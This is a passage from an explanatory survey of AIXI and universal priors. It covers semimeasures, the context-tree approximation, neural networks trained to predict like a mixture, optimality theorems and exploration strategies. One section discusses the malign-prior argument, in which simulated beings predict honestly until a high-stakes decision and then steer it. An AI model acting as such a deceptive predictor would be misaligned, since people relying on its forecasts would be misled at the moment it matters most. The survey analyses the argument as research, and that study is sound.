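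A two-action environment from their paper shows what is at stake. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t counts with weight 2^−t, and these weights add up to 1. Always taking action 1 is worth exactly 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

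so the agent prefers action 1.

The Choquet integral gives a different answer. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so in the worst case the agent receives a reward of 1 in every cycle once predictions stop. If they stop in cycle t, which has probability 2^−t, the agent has received 2 in each earlier cycle and counts 1 for each cycle from t on, for a total of 2 − 2^−(t−1). Averaging over t gives 4/3, and the agent prefers action 2.

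Another option is normalisation, which Solomonoff used. It ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining predictions so that they add up to one, which removes the danger from the calculation.

| What happens to the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
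| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The Choquet value depends on which rewards the agent considers possible. If the agent also considers a reward of 0 possible, even though this environment never gives it, the worst continuation gives 0 in every cycle and the value of action 2 falls back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that when rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's usual value. The standard definition can therefore describe either an agent that may die or one that is ignorant of the future and assumes the worst.

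Wyeth and Hutter then replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that the far future matters less and less, so a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button in cycle t, with no discounting. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but never pressing the button earns nothing. With continuity, an optimal policy exists, and the theory then covers agents that seek knowledge or another goal their designers specify.

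The ignorance reading also makes values somewhat easier to approximate. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. The death reading doesn't guarantee this when rewards can be negative. It is more flexible, though, because a designer can give an ended history any utility, whereas the Choquet integral always assigns it the utility of its worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. A better-founded form of normalisation might be preferable.

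### Could someone manipulate a universal prior?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a universal prior may give substantial weight to programs that contain intelligent beings, and that these beings may steer the predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. It has five premises:

1. The prior penalises long programs but not long running times, so a short program may simulate an entire universe for billions of years.
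2. In some universes with simple laws, intelligent life evolves and comes to control much of its surroundings.
3. Some of these beings work out that people in other universes base important decisions on a universal prior, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. The program that simulates their universe prints data from some part of it, and they can control what that part contains.
5. They reproduce another world's observations accurately until an important decision is due, and then alter the predictions.

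As long as such a program's predictions are accurate, evidence does not change the ratio of its weight to an honest program's. The prior sets that ratio, and it favors the shorter program. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe that produces intelligent life. The estimate starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, which programmers have written in as few as 6 bytes. Xu compares this estimate with the roughly one million bytes needed to describe the observations of someone about to make an important decision with a universal prior.

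An honest program must also describe its universe and locate a particular sensor within it. The manipulators may have an advantage because they only care about sensors that feed important decisions. Xu estimates that they need to consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions within those. This shortens their program by about 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies its weight by a billion to a trillion.

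An obvious objection is that a program that predicts well and then switches to manipulation must be longer than one that keeps predicting well. Xu replies that the switch isn't written into the program but follows from the choices of the beings inside it, just as wars follow from physics without being written into a short description of it. Another objection is that manipulators with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that weights fall exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe may outweigh all its rivals.

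Michael Cohen raised a deeper problem in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The beings cannot observe which part of their universe the program prints. Cohen considers a machine with 80 instructions for output, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, about 10^38. Nothing inside the simulation is evidence for any of them, so intelligence does not help the beings guess the right one.

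Christiano replied that the beings do not need to guess correctly, because they can write the same message in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or structures the size of stars, and can disregard outputs that nobody could control. An honest program also has to single out the readings of one camera on Earth, which Christiano thinks takes more bits than singling out something conspicuous. Cohen's point limits how often manipulators would succeed, but the argument only requires them to do better than the honest program.

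*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a further doubt, about computing power. The argument requires that understanding a universal prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A reply given there is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency.

Wyeth had rejected the argument but partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior includes no assumption that a predictor's data come from a predictor's sensors rather than, say, the inside of a star. An honest program must therefore use bits to point to an intelligent observer, whereas a universe full of intelligent simulators supplies that information with almost no extra bits.

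Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the argument that it is malign depends on so many assumptions. The other universe must be simple, have vast computing power and evolve intelligent life fairly early, and that life must care about influencing worlds it cannot visit. Our own universe must be computable. The threat should also fade with time, because only moments with short descriptions are convenient points for intervention, and there are few of them. Each one that passes without interference is evidence against manipulation, though the threat could take many years to fade.

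The theorems on prediction error limit the total error but not its timing, so they do not rule out manipulation. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter used them to argue that a version of the prior with limits on program length and running time would behave well. Another replied that a manipulator can wait until a false prediction matters most. If the true environment has a description of 10,000 bits, the bound allows many confident mistakes, and a single one could do harm.

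David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior is not essential and that more general reasoning can replace that part of the argument. Settling the dispute over the prior itself requires comparing the lengths of two shortest programs, and no algorithm can compute such lengths in general. The estimates in bits are guesses, and a 20-bit change in either direction shifts the odds by a factor of about a million. Christiano's argument gives a reason to distrust the prior in high-stakes decisions, but it doesn't show that manipulation would occur.

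### An approximation with context trees

Any agent that runs on a real computer has to use a smaller class of candidate environments. Neth argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always converge with more data, so the two standard defences of the theory, that its priors converge and that computers can approximate them, are in tension.

The best-known early approximation is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues presented in 2009. It replaces the class of all programs with context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit by looking at the last few bits, and the number of bits it looks at may depend on what they are. There are 677 such trees with a depth of at most 4, and 458,330 with a depth of at most 5. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates the exact mixture over all of them without listing them. At every node of the deepest tree,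 it computes

P(node) = ½ × P(no further context) + ½ × P(left branch) × P(right branch)

The first term covers the possibility that earlier bits make no difference, and predicts from the counts of 0s and 1s seen at this node. The second covers the possibility that one more bit of context matters. The repeated factor of ½ gives smaller trees larger weights, much as 2^−K(ν) favors simpler environments. Each new bit changes only the nodes that match the current context, so the computation per bit grows in proportion to the depth, while the number of trees roughly squares with each additional level.

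The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead of expectimax. It samples possible futures from the mixture, samples more futures for actions that have done well so far, and estimates the rest of each future by playing random moves.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent, without telling it the rules, on small problems including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable bias. With enough experience and search, the same program came close to optimal play. In a version of Pac-Man where it saw only part of the board, it learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points. The results were notable for a general agent at the time, though the problems are tiny by present standards.

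### Networks that learn to predict like a mixture

A neural network can approximate a mixture without storing a list of candidates or applying Bayes' rule. The training procedure draws an environment at random according to its prior weight, generates a sequence from it, and trains the network to predict each next symbol. It then repeats this with a new environment. The penalty is the log-loss, the logarithm of one over the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came. Sequences generated in this way follow the mixture ξ exactly. For a predictor p,

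expected log-loss of p = expected log-loss of ξ + D(ξ, p)

where D measures how far p is from ξ and is zero only when they agree. The best possible network therefore predicts exactly as the mixture does.

The left lever from the first section shows how this happens. It pays with probability 0.9 under environment A, which has weight 0.25, and 0.3 under B, which has weight 0.75. In 100,000 training sequences, about 45,000 begin with a payment, half of them from A and half from B. A second payment follows in about 20,250 of those from A and 6,750 of those from B. That is 27,000 out of 45,000, or 0.6, the same figure Bayes' rule gave. The network only has to learn how often a second payment follows the first, and the posterior weights are implicit in those frequencies.

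Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this idea to Solomonoff's prior. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained several kinds of network on the output. Larger networks predicted better, and training on this data also helped with other kinds of sequence. When they trained networks on sequences from random context trees, the large ones performed about as well as context tree weighting, which is the exact mixture for that case. This is good evidence that networks can learn to behave like a mixture over a rich but limited class, but weaker evidence about the universal prior, because no exact solution is available there for comparison.

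*From AGI to ASI* extends the reasoning to large language models, citing a 2026 paper by Genewein and colleagues in the journal *Entropy*. On this view, training a large model to predict text from the internet approximates universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. The prior then comes from the training data instead of program lengths on a chosen machine. *From AGI to ASI* suggests broad data as a practical answer to the problem of choosing the machine.

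The log-loss is averaged over the training distribution, so errors on very rare sequences add almost nothing to it. A network trained to match the mixture may therefore do so closely on typical data and still update badly after a history to which the prior assigns extremely low probability.

A predictor also needs a way to choose actions. Kim and Lee describe an agent that moves most of the planning into the prediction. It predicts the total reward over the next H cycles, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M, instead of predicting percepts and searching through possible futures. *From AGI to ASI* counts such work as support for the idea that a sufficiently good predictor could do most of what AIXI does. It also notes that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

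### AIXI as an upper limit

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind researchers including Hutter and Shane Legg published in June 2026, uses AIXI as the end point of a scale of machine intelligence. Forecasts of superintelligence usually extend trends in current systems, whereas AIXI provides an upper bound. It does so because Legg and Hutter measure intelligence as expected reward under a universal prior, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that reward.

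AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so it should be compared with an untrained network and its training method. A fair test against a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

The DeepMind researchers compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which limits the efficiency of engines but does not explain how to build one. They acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The analogy is imperfect because AIXI's bound depends on the universal machine, while the thermodynamic bound is the same for every engineer. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to the best actions in its actual environment.

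## What acting on a mixture guarantees

If the true environment μ is among its candidates, a mixture agent learns to predict what will happen to it, even with a poor prior. The guarantees about its rewards are weaker. They depend on which other environments are candidates and, for the largest sets of candidates, on the prior.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose μ is deterministic and the agent always predicts the percept with the highest probability under the mixture. When the agent is wrong, another percept had at least as much probability as the actual one, so the actual one had at most 1/2, and ξ(h) falls by at least half. But by the dominance inequality, ξ(h) never falls below the prior weight w(μ). If w(μ) is 1/1000, the agent can make at most nine mistakes ever, because ten halvings would take ξ(h) below 1/1000.

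When the environment involves chance, even a forecaster who knows μ makes mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* bounds how many more a forecaster using the mixture makes. If the forecaster who knows μ is expected to make 10,000 mistakes, one whose mixture initially gave μ a weight of one in a thousand is expected to make at most about 760 more.

To choose well, an agent needs accurate probabilities, and a low count of prediction mistakes does not guarantee them. Suppose the symbol 1 appears with probability 1/3, but a forecaster believes the probability is 1/4. The forecaster predicts 0 every time, as would someone who knew the true probability, so the two make the same mistakes. Now suppose a ticket costs one coin and pays 3.5 coins when 1 appears. Its expected payout is about 1.17 coins, but the forecaster would calculate 0.875 and refuse it.

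### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the mixture's probabilities become correct. Once the agent's policy is fixed, μ and ξ each give a probability to every event in the agent's future, including events about the unlimited future, such as "the lever will pay infinitely often". The total variation distance between μ and ξ is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. They showed that this distance shrinks to zero with probability one as the history grows, provided ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. The mixture meets this condition because ξ gives each event at least w(μ) times its probability under μ.

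QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a full proof, derives an exact formula for the distance. For a mixture, it becomes

distance after h = (expected remaining change in w(μ | h)) / (2 × w(μ | h))

The numerator is the expected gap, under ξ, between the current posterior weight of μ and its limit. The weight has a limit because it stays between 0 and 1 and its expected next value under ξ always equals its current value, so the numerator goes to zero. The denominator does not go to zero because, if μ is true, the posterior weight of μ has probability zero of converging to zero.

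In the two-lever example from the first section, suppose environment A is true and the agent pulls only the left lever. The evidence will eventually single out one candidate, and the formula reduces to one minus the weight of A. The distance starts at 0.75, falls to 0.5 after a payment, and rises to 0.875 if the next pull pays nothing, so it can rise for a while before it falls to zero.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on ξ is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. Each spreads belief smoothly over all possible biases, but one begins by giving heads a probability of 1/9 and the other 8/9. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, while the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. Neither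 observer ever merges with the truth in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, because both give probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65, and no number of tosses changes that. A mixture that gave positive weight to this exact coin would merge with the truth.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes convergence under a universal prior as both fast and slow, because on a sequence that a program can generate, the number of mistakes is bounded, but the probability assigned to the correct next symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable function.

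### Learning only along the path taken

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions over futures it produces in them. So as the agent's predictions merge with the true probabilities, its estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value. This result, called on-policy value convergence, holds for any policy the agent follows.

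The guarantee does not cover policies the agent does not follow. In the lever example, the agent might give A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75, with a discount factor of 0.2. Pulling left first then costs 0.05 coins in expected reward, because under the mixture left pays with probability 0.45 and right with probability 0.5. The agent may learn from the pull that A is true, in which case left pays 0.4 coins more per cycle than right. But even perfect knowledge from the second cycle on would be worth only 0.25 × 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 0.025 coins. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls right, learns nothing that distinguishes A from B, and faces the same choice in every later cycle. If A is true, it forecasts its own rewards perfectly throughout but earns 0.5 coins per cycle when it could earn 0.9.

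An agent can learn more by occasionally deviating from its usual policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) studies an agent that plans with its leading candidates instead of the whole mixture, and proves that all these candidates' forecasts merge with the truth. If, at infinitely many moments, the agent also has at least some fixed probability of imitating another policy, its forecasts of that policy's consequences converge at those moments too.

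### No policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere

An agent cannot know the true environment μ in advance, so Hutter compares policies across all the candidate environments. He proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one.

The proof takes one line. Let π be the Bayes-optimal policy and suppose that a rival ρ had V(ρ, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every ν, with a strict inequality for at least one. Every weight is positive, so multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

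V(ρ, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(ρ, ν) > Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

This contradicts the definition of π as the policy with the highest value in ξ. The two equalities hold by the linearity of value from the second section.

Many policies are Pareto-optimal. In the three-action example from the second section, with one cycle left, all three actions are Pareto-optimal, and each is the best choice for some weights. When there are finitely many candidates and policies can be randomised, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of values, though some weights may be zero. Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and points out that a designer might gladly accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many.

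A second theorem, which Hutter calls balanced Pareto optimality, limits such exchanges. For every rival ρ,

Σ w(ν) [V(π, ν) − V(ρ, ν)] ≥ 0

The weighted gains from switching to ρ can never exceed the weighted losses. If ρ does worse than π in only one environment λ, by an amount Δ, then its gain in any other environment η is at most

(w(λ) / w(η)) × Δ

With the weights 2^−K(ν), this rule favours simple environments. Suppose one environment has a 10-bit description and another has a 20-bit description, so the simpler one has 1,024 times the weight. A rival policy that gives up 0.5 in the complex environment can gain at most about 0.0005 in the simple one. But the Bayes-optimal policy may forgo a gain of 0.5 in the complex environment to avoid losing 0.0005 in the simple one, and still be optimal under its own weights.

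### The self-optimising theorem

Neither kind of Pareto optimality guarantees that the agent comes close to the best reward available in the true environment. A policy is self-optimising if, in every candidate environment, its average reward per cycle approaches the best achievable as the horizon m grows. Hutter proves that if some policy is self-optimising for a list of candidates, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. A designer can therefore show that planning on the mixture is self-optimising by finding one learning method, however crude, that is self-optimising for the same candidates.

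The theorem follows from a lemma about losses. Define the loss of a policy in ν as the best achievable value there minus the policy's own value, so that no loss is negative. Let ρ be the crude method and let Δ be its average loss, weighted by the prior. For the Bayes-optimal policy π and any candidate ν,

w(ν) × loss of π in ν ≤ weighted average loss of π ≤ Δ

The first inequality holds because the average contains the term for ν and no negative terms. The second holds because the policy with the highest average value has the lowest average loss. Dividing by the weight gives

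loss of π in ν ≤ Δ / w(ν)

If ρ's loss per cycle goes to zero in every candidate, so does the weighted average of that loss over the candidates. This holds even for an infinite list, because finitely many candidates have almost all the weight and the rest can add almost nothing to the average. The weight w(ν) stays fixed as m grows, so π's loss per cycle in ν also goes to zero.

Dividing by w(ν) can make the bound very weak at any finite horizon. For an environment with weight 2^−20, the bound on π's average loss is about a million times the average loss of ρ. If ρ loses 0.001 per cycle on average, the lemma guarantees only that π loses at most 1,049 per cycle, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss then can't exceed 1. The next table shows the horizon at which the lemma first guarantees that π loses at most 0.01 per cycle, assuming that ρ loses m^(−1/3)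 per cycle on average.

| Prior weight of the true environment | Cycles needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 million |
| 2^−10 | about 10^15 |
| 2^−20 | about 10^24 |

At a billion cycles per second, the last row comes to more than 36 million years.

The agent may do far better than this worst case, but the bound can also be almost exact. Suppose the agent must choose once, at the start, whether to buy permanent insurance. In a likely environment, insurance reduces reward by one millionth of a unit per cycle. In an unlikely environment, with weight 2^−20, an agent without insurance loses the full unit in every cycle. Buying insurance has an average loss of about 0.00000100 per cycle and declining it has an average loss of about 0.00000095, so the Bayes-optimal agent declines. In the unlikely environment, it then loses 1 unit per cycle, close to the lemma's bound of 1.05.

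Hutter's first version of the theorem compares a different policy for each horizon, so it does not describe one agent improving over time. A version with discounting does, and it replaces the prior weight of μ in the lemma with the posterior weight, which stays above zero for the same reason as in the proof of merging.

### Where the theorem applies

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic, in Hutter's sense, if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. The agent can then always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Slot machines with fixed odds are a simple case.

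To show that a self-optimising policy exists, Hutter describes a crude one. It acts at random for about m^(2/3) of the m cycles, uses the results to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a horizon of a million cycles, the random phase lasts 10,000 cycles, or 1% of the total. The error of an estimate falls with the square root of the number of trials, so 10,000 trials leave an error of around 1%, up to a constant that depends on the environment. The average reward lost per cycle, whether to exploration or to imperfect estimates, shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3). By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimising, and its loss shrinks at least this fast when the list of candidates is finite.

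With discounting, the agent must also become more patient over time. Hutter requires the ratio between successive discount factors to approach one, as it does when the reward in cycle k has weight 1/k². With these weights, an agent looks about 1,000 cycles ahead in cycle 1,000 and about a million ahead in cycle 1,000,000. The usual scheme multiplies by the same γ in every cycle, so the ratio stays at γ and never approaches one. For example, the agent with the discount factor of 0.2 never finds out that the left lever is better, even though both of its candidate environments are ergodic.

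If mistakes can be permanent, there may be no self-optimising policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two environments. In one, taking action α first gives a reward of 0 forever, and taking β first gives a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Any policy that does well in one environment does badly in the other, and choosing by coin toss loses half the reward on average in both. The class of all computable environments contains this pair, so the self-optimising theorem does not apply to AIXI.

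### With all computable environments, every policy is Pareto-optimal

Hutter's proof of Pareto optimality covers AIXI, since it requires only that the mixture's weights be positive. But Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in any class containing all computable environments, every policy is Pareto-optimal, even one that repeats the same action forever, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy there.

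For any policy π, one can construct "buddy environments", which reward π and punish its rivals. Suppose a rival ρ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then take different actions after some history h that both can reach. A buddy environment produces the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment ρ does worse than π, which contradicts the assumption that ρ does at least as well everywhere.

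The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because a program needs to store only the finite history h and a single action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that randomise, by choosing an action that π takes with higher probability than ρ does. The environments in the proof have finitely many states, so the same problem arises in much smaller classes of environments.

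A buddy environment may have an extremely small prior weight, particularly if h is long. This weight does not affect Pareto optimality, because any single environment, however implausible, can prevent one policy from dominating another. Balanced Pareto optimality uses the weights, so the buddy environments do not make it trivial, but the weights come from the prior under examination.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

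Legg and Hutter proposed their measure of intelligence, expected reward under a universal prior, in 2007 to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

The second equality also follows from linearity. The most intelligent policy, the balanced Pareto-optimal policy and the Bayes-optimal policy are therefore the same by definition, as long as all three use the same weights. So AIXI's having the highest possible score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

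Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Leike and Hutter choose a universal prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. When scores are weighted by this prior, the same AIXI policy scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

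If the measure stays fixed but the agent's prior changes, an AIXI agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. This is because a "dogmatic" prior can make the agent follow almost any policy by leading it to expect worse outcomes if it deviates. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

These examples use contrived priors, and a measure built on a sensible prior might still rank agents usefully. With a suitably symmetric prior, for instance, an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. But the formula provides no test of whether a prior is sensible. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of universal machine.

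### Is optimality relative to a prior enough?

A Bayesian can reply that nobody claimed a stronger guarantee. Different policies do well in different environments, so any overall ranking has to weight the environments, and an agent can only use the weights it believes in. The guarantee still rules out some policies. An agent that samples a hypothesis and acts on it, as in the second section, can do worse by its own beliefs than if it acted on the whole mixture, and that is a fault whatever the right prior is.

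The reply is a good defence of maximising expected reward once the prior is given, but it gives a designer no reason to expect high rewards in the actual environment. For prediction, Bayesians claim more than consistency with a prior. They have long answered the objection that priors are subjective by pointing to merging: people who start with different priors but agree on which events are possible come to agree as they see the same data. The merging argument doesn't apply to agents that choose their own data, such as the two agents in the previous section that disagree about what is behind a door.

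How much the prior matters depends on the environments the agent might be in. Leike and Hutter note that ergodic Markov decision processes are an exception to their negative results if the agent's horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually approaches the best achievable value even with a dogmatic prior. In the class of all computable environments, an agent's first actions may determine how well it can ever do, and it must choose them using only its prior.

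## Why the agent may stop learning, and what exploration costs

In the example with actions A, B and C, the mixture agent lost only 0.4 by not knowing which hypothesis was true, because it could recover from a failed attempt. Suppose instead that taking A under hypothesis 2, or B under hypothesis 1, leads to zero reward forever. The wrong action then puts the agent in a trap, which is a situation it cannot leave and in which reward stays low.

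With n cycles left, starting with A has an expected total reward of 0.6n, because the agent earns 1 in every cycle with probability 0.6 and otherwise earns nothing. Taking C throughout yields an expected 0.7n. Postponing A does not help, because the agent learns nothing from C. The agent therefore takes C in every cycle, whatever the horizon. The weight of hypothesis 1 stays at 0.6, and if that hypothesis is true, the agent earns 0.7 per cycle when it could earn 1.

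This choice is right by the agent's own beliefs. A different prior would reverse it, as with the door in the third section. With a weight of 0.75 on hypothesis 1, the agent would take A and accept a 0.25 chance of falling into the trap.

### Acting well eventually

Traps put the self-optimising standard out of reach, since it compares the agent's reward with the best it could have earned from the start. A more lenient standard compares the agent with the best policy from the history it has already reached. The gap after a history h is

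gap(h) = V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

where μ is the true environment. A policy is asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every candidate environment.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes strong from weak asymptotic optimality. Strong optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability one. Weak optimality requires this only of the gap's average over all cycles so far, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes as long as the fraction of cycles they take up goes to zero. A third version, optimality in mean, requires the expected gap to go to zero, so bad mistakes may continue but their probability must go to zero. Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

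An agent can fall into a trap and still satisfy all three versions. It earns nothing there, but neither would the best policy, so the gap is zero. In the example with traps, an agent that takes A at once and sticks with it is strongly asymptotically optimal, even if A was the wrong choice. The cautious agent that always takes C is not, because its gap stays at 0.3 under hypothesis 1.

### When another try no longer pays

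Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

This can happen without any traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling a lever gives 0 until some unknown cycle, and 1 in every cycle from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the lever always giving 0, and spreads the rest over the possible starting cycles, with weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) on cycle i = 0, 1, 2, …. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

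In cycle 0, the lever already gives a reward with probability 1/4. If it doesn't, the agent loses one cycle's reward and returns to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A single try is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from playing safe, so the agent explores early.

Suppose the agent tries the lever in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will ever pay is now only 1/103. Another try, however long the agent waits, is worth at most

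(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

so the agent never tries again. If the lever starts to pay in cycle 200, the agent goes on collecting 0.5 per cycle when it could have 1. By the same calculation, a single failure in cycle 9 or later is enough to end exploration for good.

The agent loses a fixed share of value with each failed try, while the remaining chance of a discovery shrinks, so it may stop exploring. Orseau's result shows that no fixed prior removes this problem for the class of all computable environments. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the prior determines how AIXI explores before it stops, and therefore whether it avoids traps.

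### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI stick to almost any chosen policy, in four steps:

1. Choose any policy π that a program can compute, such as "always pull the left lever", and any universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that copies the probabilities of ξ as long as every action matches π. After the first action that differs, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
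3. Check that ν belongs to the class of candidates. It does, because a program can approximate ξ from below and can also work out what π would do.
4. Mix the two, with a small positive number ε:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

As a blend of a universal mixture with a single environment, ξ′ is itself universal.

As long as the agent has followed π, ν and ξ give its history the same probability. The posterior weight of ν is then

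½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.99 at the start and still is after a billion cycles. The predictions of ν and ξ differ only after the agent deviates from π, so it would have to deviate to get any evidence against ν.

Deviating from π yields 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same expected reward under both, so the agent follows π whenever that reward exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, it would accept 2% of the maximum reward forever rather than try anything else. It deviates only if the expected reward from following π later falls below ε.

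How worrying this is depends on the prior. The one constructed here deliberately gives ν a large weight, while an ordinary universal prior gives it a much smaller one. An ordinary prior also includes the opposite environment, which gives a reward of 1 forever after the same deviation. The descriptions of the two environments are about equally long, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour obedience. But if a prior does favour obedience, the agent's experience will never correct it.

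Leike and Hutter's indifference prior requires a finite lifetime of m cycles. It comes from a universal machine that reads m extra bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. With two actions, a 1 in position k swaps the action in cycle k for the other one, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. All 2^m codes have equal weight, and together they turn any sequence of m actions into every possible sequence, once each. Percepts therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits. The construction fails if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

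### Agents that keep exploring

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when it believes that exploring isn't worthwhile. The simplest method is to take a random action now and then, for example with probability 1/t in cycle t. This works for slot machines, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it can fail in general environments, where an important feature may be observable only at increasingly rare moments.

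In general environments, an agent using **Thompson sampling** draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, the number of cycles that carry all but a small share of the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a share of 1%, this is 459 cycles. The posterior weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and following its best policy. The agent also draws false hypotheses that predict higher reward, and it learns that they are false when it tests those predictions.

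*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal. In the counterexample, a better path may open at some unknown time, and the agent must take a two-step detour without reward to check it. If the path never opens, the agent still makes the detour infinitely often, and its value drops by the same amount each time. The paper left weak optimality open, but Aslanides and colleagues, as well as later authors, list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal.

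Thompson sampling can lose far more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose one lever always pays 0.999 coins, exactly one of 1,000 other levers pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 cycles, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe lever and loses about 1 coin compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 coins. In the example with traps, Thompson sampling takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so it ends up in the trap with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

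**BayesExp**, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, behaves like the ordinary mixture agent except when there is enough to learn. It measures learning by information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Taking A or B would remove all of it, and taking C would remove none. When the most informative policy's expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, BayesExp follows that policy for one effective horizon, whatever the reward. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts of exploration become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

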